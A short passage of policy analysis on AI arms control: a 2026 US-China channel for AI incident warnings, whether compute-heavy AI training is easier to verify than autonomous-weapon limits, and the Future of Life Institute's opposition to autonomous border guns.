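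In 2026, the United States opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons but agreed with China to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. A failure to agree on weapons therefore doesn't prevent all cooperation on AI. But governments give up much less by sharing warnings than by accepting limits on what they may build, so these events don't settle whether disagreement over weapons makes such limits harder to reach.

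Limits on advanced AI may also be easier for outsiders to verify than limits on autonomous guns. A gun's autonomy may be a single setting that no inspector can see, whereas training the largest AI models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are much harder to hide. If governments failed to verify a weapons treaty, that would therefore be weak evidence that they couldn't verify one on AGI.

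Border guns matter more to the argument from precedent than to the claims about speed and care. Aguirre's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that kill people. A treaty that let border guns fire at people automatically would give up the principle Aguirre most wants governments to establish, even if the guns never set off an arms race.
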